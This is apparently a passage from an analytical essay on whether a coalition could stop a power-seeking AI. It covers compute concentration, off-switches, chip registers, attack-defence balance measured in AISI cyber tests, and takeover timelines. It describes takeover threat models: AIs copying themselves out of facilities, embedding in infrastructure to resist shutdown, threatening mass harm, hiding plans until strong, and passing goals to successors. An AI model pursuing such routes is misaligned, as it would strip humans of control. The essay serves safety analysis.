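The companies that are already largest will do most of the planned spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the big data-centre operators will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the investments of the five largest were on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on outside finance. OpenAI says it has secured 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States (The Decoder, *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*), compared with the 1.9 gigawatts it used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 site will have cost $58 billion when complete, and few newcomers could pay for sites on this scale.

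All these figures are estimates, some of them rough. Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, and put DeepMind's share at 32 to 67 percent. Epoch AI's figures for chip use cover only American developers. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that the ownership data list a significant minority of chips under "Other" customers.

The argument depends most on each model's share of running compute, which nobody outside the companies knows. Published data suggest, as a rough guess, that if half of OpenAI's compute served users, that work took about 5 to 7 percent of the world's operating chips across all its models. Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet, which would bring the total to between 8 and 11 percent. A single model would account for only part of this, but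 the figures also leave out the many copies that developers run inside their training and research systems. For models that anyone can download, even the developer can't count the copies.

### Why the largest share matters most

The Herfindahl index, which economists often use to summarise concentration, works badly for the coalition argument because it doesn't show the size of the largest share. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares. If one holder has 40 percent of computing power and sixty others have 1 percent each, it is 40² + 60 × 1² = 1,660. With six equal holders it is about 1,667, even though the largest share is only 17 percent.

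Suppose that compute equals power, half the other holders join the coalition, and attack has no advantage. The critical share is then 23 percent, as in the earlier case. A power-seeker with 40 percent of the compute wins, while one that is among six equal holders, with about 17 percent, loses. The index is almost the same in both cases, so a regulator who watched only the index could barely tell them apart.

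The index does set limits on the largest share. Write the shares as fractions that add up to 1, and let *H* be the sum of their squares and *m* the largest of them. No share exceeds *m*, so *H* can't be greater than *m* times the sum of all shares, which is simply *m*. One of the squares in the sum is *m*² itself, so *m*² can't exceed *H*. Together,

*H* ≤ *m* ≤ √*H*

An index of 1,660 means *H* = 0.166, so the largest share could be anywhere from about 17 to 41 percent. That range includes cases where the coalition wins easily and cases where it has little chance.

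How the rest is divided still matters, because it affects how well the others can act together. Under Lanchester's square law, a force of 40 that fights 60 opponents one at a time, each of strength 1, destroys them all and still has a strength of √(1,600 − 60), or more than 39. If one of six equal holders attacks another, the two destroy each other and four remain. The world with one giant and sixty small holders is therefore worse for the coalition in two ways, although it scores very slightly lower on the concentration index.

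Having many holders of computing power gives little protection if their shares follow the long-tailed pattern that worried Woodside and Hendrycks, as wealth does. Suppose the second-largest holder has half as much as the largest, the third-largest has a third as much, and so on. The largest then has 28 percent of the total with 20 holders and still has 19 percent with 100. If shares fall off more steeply, so that the second-largest holder has a quarter as much as the largest and the third-largest has a ninth, going from 20 holders to 100 lowers the largest share only from 63 to 61 percent.

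On central estimates for the end of 2025, the developer using the second-most compute used nine tenths as much as the largest user, and the third used about two thirds as much. Compute use therefore did not have a long tail, but one could still appear in what the AIs achieve with their chips, for instance if one developer found a much more efficient algorithm and kept it secret.

### Spreading compute out or gathering it in

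The obvious way to keep every AI weaker than its potential opponents is to spread compute among many independent holders. Woodside and Hendrycks also favoured spreading as a protection against malfunctions, and added that it works better if the agents are not constantly trying to overpower one another.

Supporters of an international compute body want to move most of the chips used for advanced AI into a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Inspectors can watch ten large sites more closely than thousands of small ones, and can cut the electricity if something goes wrong. Concentrating the chips matters especially for running copies of a finished model. Running copies needs far less coordination between chips than training does, so an AI could spread its copies over many ordinary data centres.

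The proposal relies on a form of multi-sovereign deterrence to keep the body itself from becoming a tyrant. The body could cut off access to the chips and models it holds. Each participating state could also monitor the facilities and help halt them, first through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone.

Gathering compute like this is meant to make the coalition unnecessary, but it also weakens the coalition. If the facilities held 60 percent of the world's compute and one AI gained control of them, the other AIs would be outmatched even if they all joined the coalition and no power was lost. Restraining that AI would then depend on the off-switches. Giving more people a switch makes it more likely that someone will act in a real emergency, but also that someone will shut the facilities down without one. Suppose ten governments each have a switch and act independently.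 If each would fail to use it in half of all real emergencies, all ten would fail in only about one emergency in a thousand. But if each would also switch the facilities off by mistake, or to put pressure on the others, in 2 percent of years, at least one would do so in about 18 percent of years. Requiring several governments to agree reduces false shutdowns but increases the risk that nobody acts in time.

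People may also hesitate to use a switch that works. Hendrycks expects some AIs to embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives, which would make them harder to deactivate. If hospitals and banks depended on the central facilities, a government would need strong evidence before it cut the power.

The body would also leave many chips outside its control. Even if it had taken over all the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, about half or more of the world's operating compute would have remained elsewhere. An AI that copied itself out of the body's facilities could look for chips there, and the defenders outside would no longer have the best-equipped developers as independent allies.

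The two camps partly agree, because the location of chips is a separate matter from who controls them. Large data centres can already serve several users at once. Ten sites, each shared by many tenants with their own models, staff and passwords, would be easy to inspect and would still keep any one AI's share of computing power low. The weak point would be whatever the tenants share, such as the software that manages the machines or the cooling, since an AI that captured it could reach them all. There is a good case for concentrating chips in a few places if control stays divided. Putting most advanced compute under a single management system would give up the balance of power for an off-switch that nobody has tested against a capable AI.

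### Tracking chips

GPU tracking, the measure that Woodside and Hendrycks favoured, could work like a land register. Every advanced chip would have an identity number, manufacturers and owners would report each sale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips are at their registered locations. A regulator could add up each owner's holdings and act before one became too large. Only a small number of companies make advanced chips, which would make it easier to register them at the factory.

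Outsiders can already do part of this without anyone's permission. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images, permits and company statements to track 86 data-centre sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Its estimates of those sites' power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time. An official register could do better for new chips, but its operators would also have to find the millions already in use.

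The location of chips also reveals little about their use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States government can't know how China uses compute without a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar. Such a rule would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This would help expose a front company that rents chips for an AI, but a customer with a genuine identity can still run something dangerous.

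Theft by software is a more serious gap. When an AI breaks into a data centre and runs copies of itself there, no chip moves and no sale takes place, so every entry in the register stays correct while control passes to the AI. To notice the change, somebody has to compare what the chips are doing with what their users ordered. Woodside and Hendrycks suggested that AI models could evaluate the power of other agents and identify those that were gaining more than they needed. Such a monitor would need access to cloud companies' records of running programs, which the companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

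### Capping one holder's share

A cap would limit any single holder to a set share of the world's compute, say 15 percent. A company near the limit would have to stop expanding, or sell or rent out some of its chips. The cap would not stop an AI from stealing compute, but the AI would start with a smaller share. To reach 20 percent, an AI that starts with 10 percent has to capture more of other people's machines than one that starts with 15.

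The first difficulty is deciding which share to cap. A limit on ownership would force Google to sell chips, but it would allow a developer to rent from five owners and use more computing power than any of them owns. A limit on use would cover that developer, but not a model that thousands of separate customers run on their own chips. Only a limit on the copies of one model would address the danger directly, and no regulator could enforce it with the figures now available. Companies could report how much compute each model runs on without revealing how the model works, so regulators could reasonably ask for that number before they set a cap.

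Even a simple cap on compute use would cause disputes over measurement. Based on Epoch AI's ranges, DeepMind used between 6 and 21 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025, so nobody outside Google could have known whether it complied with a 15 percent limit. The right limit is also as uncertain as the critical share.

Woodside and Hendrycks recorded an objection to research on power aversion that applies equally to caps: "What entity wants to limit its power?" A government that capped only its own companies might help foreign rivals catch up. That would reduce the largest share of the world's compute, which would help the coalition, but few governments would accept it for that reason. Companies would also have a motive to split into nominally separate firms that all run the same model. Compute would then appear to be spread among several holders, but the share running one AI would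 be as large as before.

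## Whether attack or defence has the advantage

An AI and a coalition with equal power may not be evenly matched, because the outcome can depend heavily on the stopping ratio *d*, the amount of power the coalition needs to stop one unit of the power-seeker's power. With *je* = 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the critical share is 37.5 percent if defence is twice as efficient as attack (*d* = 0.5), 23 percent at *d* = 1 and 9 percent at *d* = 3.

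If compute were the same as power, an AI that captured all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have had 11 to 15 percent of all power. It would have lost under the first two values of *d* and won under the third. Against an AI with half of all power, the coalition wins only if *je* is greater than *d*, so a coalition with *je* = 0.3 would need defence to be more than three times as efficient as attack.

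### What could favour the power-seeker

A defender has to protect every machine, account and employee, while an attacker can choose which to target. An attacker can also gain something even if most attempts fail. If an AI tries to break into a thousand companies and gets into one, defenders still have an intruder to deal with. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, partly because agents can work on many targets in parallel. That makes it worthwhile to attack small or unusual systems, which attackers used to ignore because each one took so much manual effort.

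A weaker party can also hold off a stronger one by threatening mass harm. A power-seeking AI that controls an electricity grid could threaten to destroy it if anyone tries to shut the AI down. The coalition might then hold back even if it could win, because losing the grid would do too much harm. A country with a few nuclear warheads can deter one with thousands in much the same way. The threat is less credible if the AI needs the same grid to run.

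An AI that can copy itself is hard to destroy completely. If investigators have a 99 percent chance of finding each hidden copy, and the chances are independent, they will find all 100 copies only about 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 copies, they will almost certainly miss some. This matters less if stopping the AI means keeping it weak rather than destroying every copy. A copy that survives on a few stolen chips can't do much until it gets more, and the most capable models need specialised hardware, which limits where they can hide. Keeping the surviving copies from getting more chips may therefore take much less power than finding every copy, but somebody has to keep doing it.

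Cooperative AIs also have to respect the law, wait for human approval and avoid harming bystanders. If a power-seeker runs on a hospital's computers, the coalition may need the hospital's consent before doing anything to those computers. The coalition could lower *d* by dropping these restraints, but humans would then depend on a powerful group of AIs that acts without permission.

### What could favour the coalition

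Defenders start with control of the infrastructure. A cloud company can close a customer's account or disconnect a machine without breaking into anything. Police can seize equipment, and banks can freeze money. Defenders can also act openly, by publishing a warning, hiring thousands of people or asking rivals for help. A power-seeker has to do much of its preparation in secret, and each extra helper or rented server gives somebody another chance to notice. Defenders can also patch systems before an attack, and one company's patch protects everyone who installs it.

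An advantage for attackers can also help the coalition, which has to attack to remove a power-seeking AI from machines the AI has captured. If computers are easy to break into, the captured ones may be too. However, the coalition has to protect the rest of society at the same time, while the AI may be willing to abandon most of its machines.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, wrote in a Facebook post he labelled as not really serious that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others would merely need to build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that, with the same computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all its power to that goal, while the general AI also had to work on taking over the world (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*).

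Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the label to refer to this proposal but replied only to LeCun's other remarks. He agreed that any danger was probably still a few decades away, which was a common view in 2016. But he rejected the picture of a malevolent machine, because the concern was about AIs that harm people incidentally while pursuing other goals. This is also a problem for the specialist, because an AI that isn't malevolent may look useful for a long time, and people would have to recognise the danger before using the specialist against it.

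LeCun's point about divided effort is reasonable. If a power-seeker uses 60 percent of its power to expand and 40 percent to protect itself, *d* might fall from 1 to 0.4, which would raise the critical share from 23 to 43 percent when *je* is 0.3. But the AI could postpone its expansion until it had dealt with the specialist. LeCun also cited narrow programs that beat people at chess and Go, but the rules of those games fix what each side may do. Outside a game, a power-seeker could leave the specialist alone and persuade its owners to switch it off. LeCun also assumed equal computing resources, which is doubtful when compute is concentrated.

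### Whether defenders can copy a winning strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), examines a more general reason to expect the larger side to do well. The name comes from mathematics. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

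Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the distant future.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as good at gaining influence, together they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Likewise, an AI that starts with 40 percent should keep about 40 percent. The assumption therefore implies that seeking power doesn't in itself increase an AI's share of influence, but not that a coalition can defeat such an AI. To defeat it, the groups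 would have to do better together than separately.

Christiano also discussed how the assumption could fail. Humans need AIs they can trust to plan and act for them, so if the alignment problem remains unsolved, they can't copy what an unaligned AI does with its own intelligence. Human bodies are fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill people without facing the same threat. People may also be vulnerable to manipulation, or may prefer to spend their resources now rather than compete for the distant future.

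Human supervision could also cause a coalition to fail. If a plan is too complex for people to understand, they can't safely approve a copy of it, and an AI that keeps checking what its users want may fall behind one that doesn't. This would be a problem even if every AI in the coalition were perfectly loyal.

Threats of mass harm are a more serious problem for the argument, because carrying them out can reduce how much there is to divide. The 99 groups keep their 99 percent when the two sides compete over a fixed total. But an AI that can destroy most of that total can demand a larger share than its resources would otherwise get it.

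### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Both sides will put more AI into attack and defence over time. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both sides' investments grow together. One of its measures is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that lets an attacker succeed, which is close to *d* with the coalition as defender. The paper finds that this ratio usually isn't constant. In two simple models, one of cyberattacks and one of ground invasions, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

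The cyberattack model concerns software flaws that the defender hasn't found. Let a system contain *N* flaws, and let the attacker and the defender find *A* and *D* of them at random. A fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* remains unknown to the defender, so the expected number that only the attacker knows is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 99 each it is about 1. The attacker gains at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so the attacker mostly finds flaws that the defender already knows.

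The model also shows that a defender can find nine times as many flaws as the attacker and still be vulnerable if a single flaw is enough for an attack. When the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender finds 90, the attacker is left with one usable flaw on average.

Two of Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifying assumptions favour the defender, and a third favours the attacker. They assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, although real software changes constantly. They also count a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, although somebody still has to write a repair and install it. The assumption that favours the attacker is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

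In the short term, automated searching for software flaws could favour either attackers or defenders. In the long run, defence would have a decisive advantage if tools could find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. By searching together and sharing what it finds, a coalition could reach that point sooner than ten companies that each protect only their own systems, and so spend less time in the range where more AI helps the attacker.

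### Tests with and without defenders

AI attacks on computer networks are easier to measure than most parts of the coalition argument. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An AI must complete 32 steps to gain full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

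In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole sequence, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10.

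These networks had no active defenders, and the AI faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network. The results show that an AI can take over a small, poorly protected network on its own, but AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The absence of defenders matters a great deal because a long attack would give them many chances to notice it. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of completing each step undiscovered, and the chances are independent, it completes all 32 steps undiscovered about 19 percent of the time. A defender who watches the whole network needs to catch the intruder only once, if somebody responds to the alarm. AISI announced in April that it would build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses. As of late October 2026, AISI had listed no post with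 a title that mentioned a result from such a network.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time on various undefended networks, but 0 to 55 percent once AI defenders were present. In one simulation of a military intelligence network, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines for 48 minutes. In a company network, it tripled the time to the first break-in and reduced the number of captured machines by 45 percent. On another set of networks, the best defences stopped attackers from reaching any target and cost as little as $1.31 per session. The defenders' ability to monitor the network was decisive. The defenders also made some of the same security mistakes as human teams.

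Ordinary protections also help after a break-in. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could keep their access to a machine they had already entered, on 128 tasks with up to three tries each. Turning on the system's built-in security controls lowered their success rate by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5 and 13.3 percent. Many agents mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and repeated it with small changes. More capable agents might recognise the block and try something else, so this effect may shrink.

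*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches of 15 minutes between two teams of AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had to protect its own while attacking the other's. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, and attackers gained access in 28.3 percent. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9 percent when success also required keeping the machine's services fully available, and to 15.2 percent when it further required that no attacker got in.

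Neither of the two lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate. But with only 46 team results, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this doesn't show that attack and defence are equally strong. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the software the agents used. The drop from 54 to 15 percent is still informative, because a coalition that protects hospitals and banks has to meet the strictest of these standards.

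Attack and defence can differ in cost even when they succeed equally often. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research in which one kind of attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences detected only about 62 percent of cases. The paper predicts that defensive AI will eventually restore the balance, but notes that attackers can also target the defending AIs. A ratio from a single kind of attack is a poor estimate of *d* for a whole conflict. To measure *d* directly, researchers would have to vary how much compute each side gets until both sides win equally often, which none of these experiments did.

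### Early access for defenders

Defenders can gain an advantage by using strong models before attackers get them, and programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak give defenders early access for this reason. The head start may be short. AISI found that the best models anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks in mid-2026. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

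The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a test of how much defenders can do in about a month. Teams from nine public organisations used AI models to search their published code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Existing safeguards covered some of these. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

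Models produced possible weaknesses far faster than people could check them. The government's report notes that finding a weakness didn't fix it, because each repair still had to go through the normal process of review and installation. AISI had similar success in July 2026, when every model it tried on its own research platform found weaknesses worth repairing. Neither exercise measured whether later attacks became less likely to succeed, which would show up as a lower *d*.

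Giving defenders early access to a new model helps most against attackers who have to wait for weaker models to catch up. A power-seeking AI may itself be the strongest model, and then it would not have to wait. If its developer uses it to search for flaws, it could withhold the ones it wants to exploit. Fixes that defenders had already made with earlier, separately trained models would still protect them, which is a good reason to start fixing flaws before the strongest model exists.

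### Biology and physical force

Even if defenders had the advantage in computer networks, it would not help much if an AI could attack by other means. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, AIs kill most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He argued that people with their own advanced AIs could use them to detect new diseases early, clean the air in buildings and secure their software. Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* (2025).

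The scenario's plot weakens Buterin's objection. Before the attack, the AIs have gained the trust of governments and run a fast-growing robot economy. They could neglect or sabotage the defences they manage, and they would have other weapons if the disease failed. The objection is stronger if independent people and AIs still control a large part of the defences.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage also depends on how fast the leader grows. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more powerful, a small lead widens. Suppose one AI has twice its rival's power, and each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its power. The leader will have three times its rival's power when it has doubled its own, and six times when it has grown fivefold. The worst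 case he described is a sudden leap, such as an improvement that multiplies compute by 100, which lets the first AI to find it pull away from all the others.

A small biological attack can do harm far beyond its starting point because a disease spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be given to each person. The stopping ratio could therefore be very high for a defence that starts only after the attack. Measures already in place, such as clean indoor air, work even before anyone identifies the disease. AISI reported in December 2025 that AI models surpassed experts with doctorates on some tests of scientific knowledge, but producing a weapon also takes materials and laboratory work.

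Defenders often have an advantage when force is physical. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. If that applied to a whole conflict, *d* would be one third, and the critical share with *je* = 0.3 would be 47 percent. But an attacker can concentrate its forces where the defender is weak. Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model has ten possible points of attack, each with room for one unit of force, and in one version the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one. If each side has two units, 1.2 of the attacker's units get through. If each side has five, none do, because the defender can hold every point strongly enough.

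A power-seeking AI would probably begin with very little physical force of its own and depend on people to guard and repair its machines, which would help defenders. Widespread military robots would weaken this advantage. If an AI could take control of them through their software, soldiers might face weapons their own side had built.

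## How much time the coalition has

A coalition that outweighs a power-seeker today may not a year from now. If the power-seeker's power grows faster than everyone else's, it will eventually pass the critical share. The coalition has to notice, agree on a response and act before then.

### From a starting share to a deadline

Let *s*₀ be the power-seeker's share at the start, and let *D* be the time in which the ratio of its power to everyone else's doubles. That ratio starts at *s*₀/(1 − *s*₀) and has to reach *s\**/(1 − *s\**). The number of doublings in between is the base-2 logarithm of the second divided by the first, so the time until the power-seeker reaches the critical share is

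*T* = *D* · log₂[ (*s\**/(1 − *s\**)) / (*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)) ]

Suppose the power-seeker starts with 2 percent of all power and *D* is four months. The starting ratio is 2/98, or 1/49. If the critical share is one sixth, the ratio has to reach 1/5, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. If the critical share is one half, the ratio has to reach 1, which takes about 5.6 doublings, or 22 months.

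| Starting share *s*₀ | Doubling time *D* | Time if *s\** is one sixth | Time if *s\** is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 2% | 1 month | 3.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 10% | 4 months | 3.4 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 1 month | 0.8 months | 3.2 months |

Nobody has measured *D*, and four months is only an assumption. *D* depends on the difference between two growth rates. If the power-seeker's power doubles four times a year and everyone else's doubles once, the ratio of its power to theirs doubles three times a year, and *D* is four months. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant and there is no deadline.

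The critical ratio equals *je*/*d*, so a coalition that doubles *je*/*d* gains one *D*. That is four months in the example, but only a week if *D* is a week. Better coordination therefore gains the coalition less time against an AI that grows faster.

The formula also assumes smooth growth. If the AI took over its developer overnight and its share jumped from 2 to 12 percent, the coalition would lose about 11 of its 13 months.

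The coalition can't use all of this time. Suppose it takes seven months to notice the power-seeker, two to agree on a response and three for the response to take effect. That leaves about one month of the 13. If *D* were three months instead of four, the coalition would be two months late. The power-seeker would hold only about 6 percent of all power when the coalition noticed it, so some members might see no reason to hurry.

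Partial measures can gain time. If closing rented accounts doubled *D*, it would also double the time left. The coalition could use the extra time to recruit members or repair its own systems.

### Whether one AI could pull far ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI has this advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an AI is above the critical share even if everyone else joins the coalition.

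In his Slate Star Codex reply to OpenAI's founders, Scott Alexander took seriously the possibility that one AI could get this far within weeks. He wrote that evolution took twenty million years to go from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but people needed only tens of thousands of years to go from spears to nuclear weapons. He suggested that once researchers could build an AI as clever as a cow, they might reach human intelligence and beyond mainly by making it bigger.

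The comparison is only weak evidence for a sudden leap. People got from spears to nuclear weapons mostly by building up knowledge over many generations, and one AI would have to do something similar before its rivals caught up. But the comparison shows that power can grow very quickly with little change in the brain.

Alexander also thought that a government would probably act if it noticed somebody becoming a quarter as powerful as itself. An AI would therefore have to get from that point to victory before the government could respond. Going from a quarter of the government's power to equality takes eight months if *D* is four months, and two weeks if *D* is a week. But a quarter may already be too late for the government to act. If we treat the government as the whole coalition and the critical share is one sixth, the power-seeker needs only a fifth of the coalition's power to win.

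In his essay series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Joseph Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. But he doesn't consider this obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world by then. The superintelligence's developer might have used earlier models to strengthen computer security and test the systems that monitor it, and other companies' AIs would also be improving quickly. He adds that nobody knows how much advantage a superintelligence would have over a large number of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

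Carlsmith describes humanity as being in a "global vulnerability condition" when it keeps its power only because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do, or because AIs that have a real chance of taking power choose not to. The danger could come from one AI, from several working together, or from several acting separately, so the condition can exist even if no AI has an overwhelming lead. Carlsmith thinks humanity might avoid a single dominant AI, but only with the help of other powerful AIs, which would leave people vulnerable if those AIs also stopped working for humans. He considers some form of global vulnerability likely on the default path to superintelligence.

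An AI could also act before it is sure to win. Suppose it values carrying on as normal at 60, taking power at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It then gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If the consequences of failure are milder, so that a failed attempt is worth 50, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The formula gives the date when the power-seeker would win, but it could try earlier and do serious harm. The coalition can delay an attempt by making success less likely or the consequences of failure worse for the AI.

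In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several, which they call the polarity problem. In their simplest model, two power-seeking AIs go through the same stages of development, one some time behind the other. The leader knows that it is ahead and prepares an attack, while the other prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

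attack time < lag + defence time

Here the lag is how many days the second AI is behind the first. Suppose the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 3. If the lag is 15 days, the second AI finishes its defence after 18 days and survives. If the lag is 60 days, the first AI defeats it 30 days before it can start its defence.

The model assumes that both AIs need the same amount of time to become dangerous, so that time cancels out. In the model, slow progress therefore helps the second AI only if it also shortens the lag or slows attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to be shorter when many projects compete and longer when capabilities improve in unpredictable jumps.

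The result depends on the reader's beliefs. For example, someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single survivor at 92 percent or more. This figure illustrates the model and is not a forecast.

Later versions of the model let the AIs choose what to do. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has more reason to defend itself, because if it prepares an attack, a stronger rival might strike in the meantime. Having more rivals also favours defence, because the leader has to divide its resources between them and win every contest. If it had a 92 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, and the contests were independent, it would defeat all ten only 43 percent of the time.

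Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider several superintelligences safer for humans than one. If each has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a large group would probably include some allies, whereas a single survivor would have only a 10 percent chance of being one. They also warn that humans could be casualties of a long war between AIs.

The model leaves out most of what a coalition would do. In it, the rivals defend themselves separately, and humans have no system for finding and disabling dangerous AIs. A rival that survives an attack in the model has not restrained the attacker. A coalition could shorten the defence time by pooling its defences, and could prevent the attack by acting against the leader first.

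### How long leads have lasted

Recent leads in AI development have been short. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, had lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models typically kept it for about seven weeks.

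This is evidence that no sudden leap had happened by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence that none will happen later, especially if AIs do more of the research that produces better AIs.

A company can stay ahead longer than any of its models. In Epoch AI's scores for February to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro held the top score in turn. The lead was sometimes very small. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

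Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that they lagged closed models by an average of four months in the period from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer clearly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

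Epoch AI reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with a range of four to 14 months. In 2025, it found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. People with ordinary computers could therefore use fairly recent AI to defend themselves, but a power-seeker that needed only last year's abilities could also hide on those computers.

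A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI is improving. If every AI's power doubles every four months, a rival with equal resources that is four months behind has half the leader's power. If power doubles every month, the same rival has one sixteenth. With ten such rivals, the leader would have about 17 percent of the total power in the first case and about 62 percent in the second.

Short leads are also less reassuring if attacks are quick. A seven-week lead is much shorter than the year GPT-4 had, but it is still long enough for an attack that takes three days. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader would win easily.

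Public scores may not reflect the real lead. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Anthropic's partners, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. If two companies both hold back their best models for three months, the public scores could show the wrong one in front. The AIs themselves might not know which of them is strongest, which gives each a reason to be cautious about attacking.

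A company with the best model doesn't necessarily have an AI that outweighs all others. The index measures performance on tests, and the top model only has to beat the second-best one. To reach the critical share, an AI would also need compute, access and other resources on a scale comparable with everyone else's. By central estimates, no single developer used more than about 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

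The company's staff, older models and monitoring systems also share in its lead, and they could all help restrain its newest model. This protection weakens if successive models have the same unwanted goals and each helps its successor. The company's lead would then be much like the lead of a single AI.

If developers replace their models every few months, a power-seeking AI that waits for a better moment may lose its access before it is strong enough to win. It might therefore act early, when the coalition has a better chance of stopping it, or try to pass its goals to the next model.

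### Noticing a power-seeker in time

A power-seeking AI has good reason to hide its plans until it is strong, and researchers call the moment when it stops hiding them a treacherous turn. Woodside and Hendrycks favoured research into detecting when a model's outputs differ from what it internally represents as true, as a way to expose such plans early. They also noted the objection that a model might tend to gain power without representing this as a plan, in which case this kind of detection would find nothing.

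Hiding may also slow the AI's growth, because growing quickly could leave traces. Good monitoring can therefore help even when it detects nothing, because it makes *D* longer.

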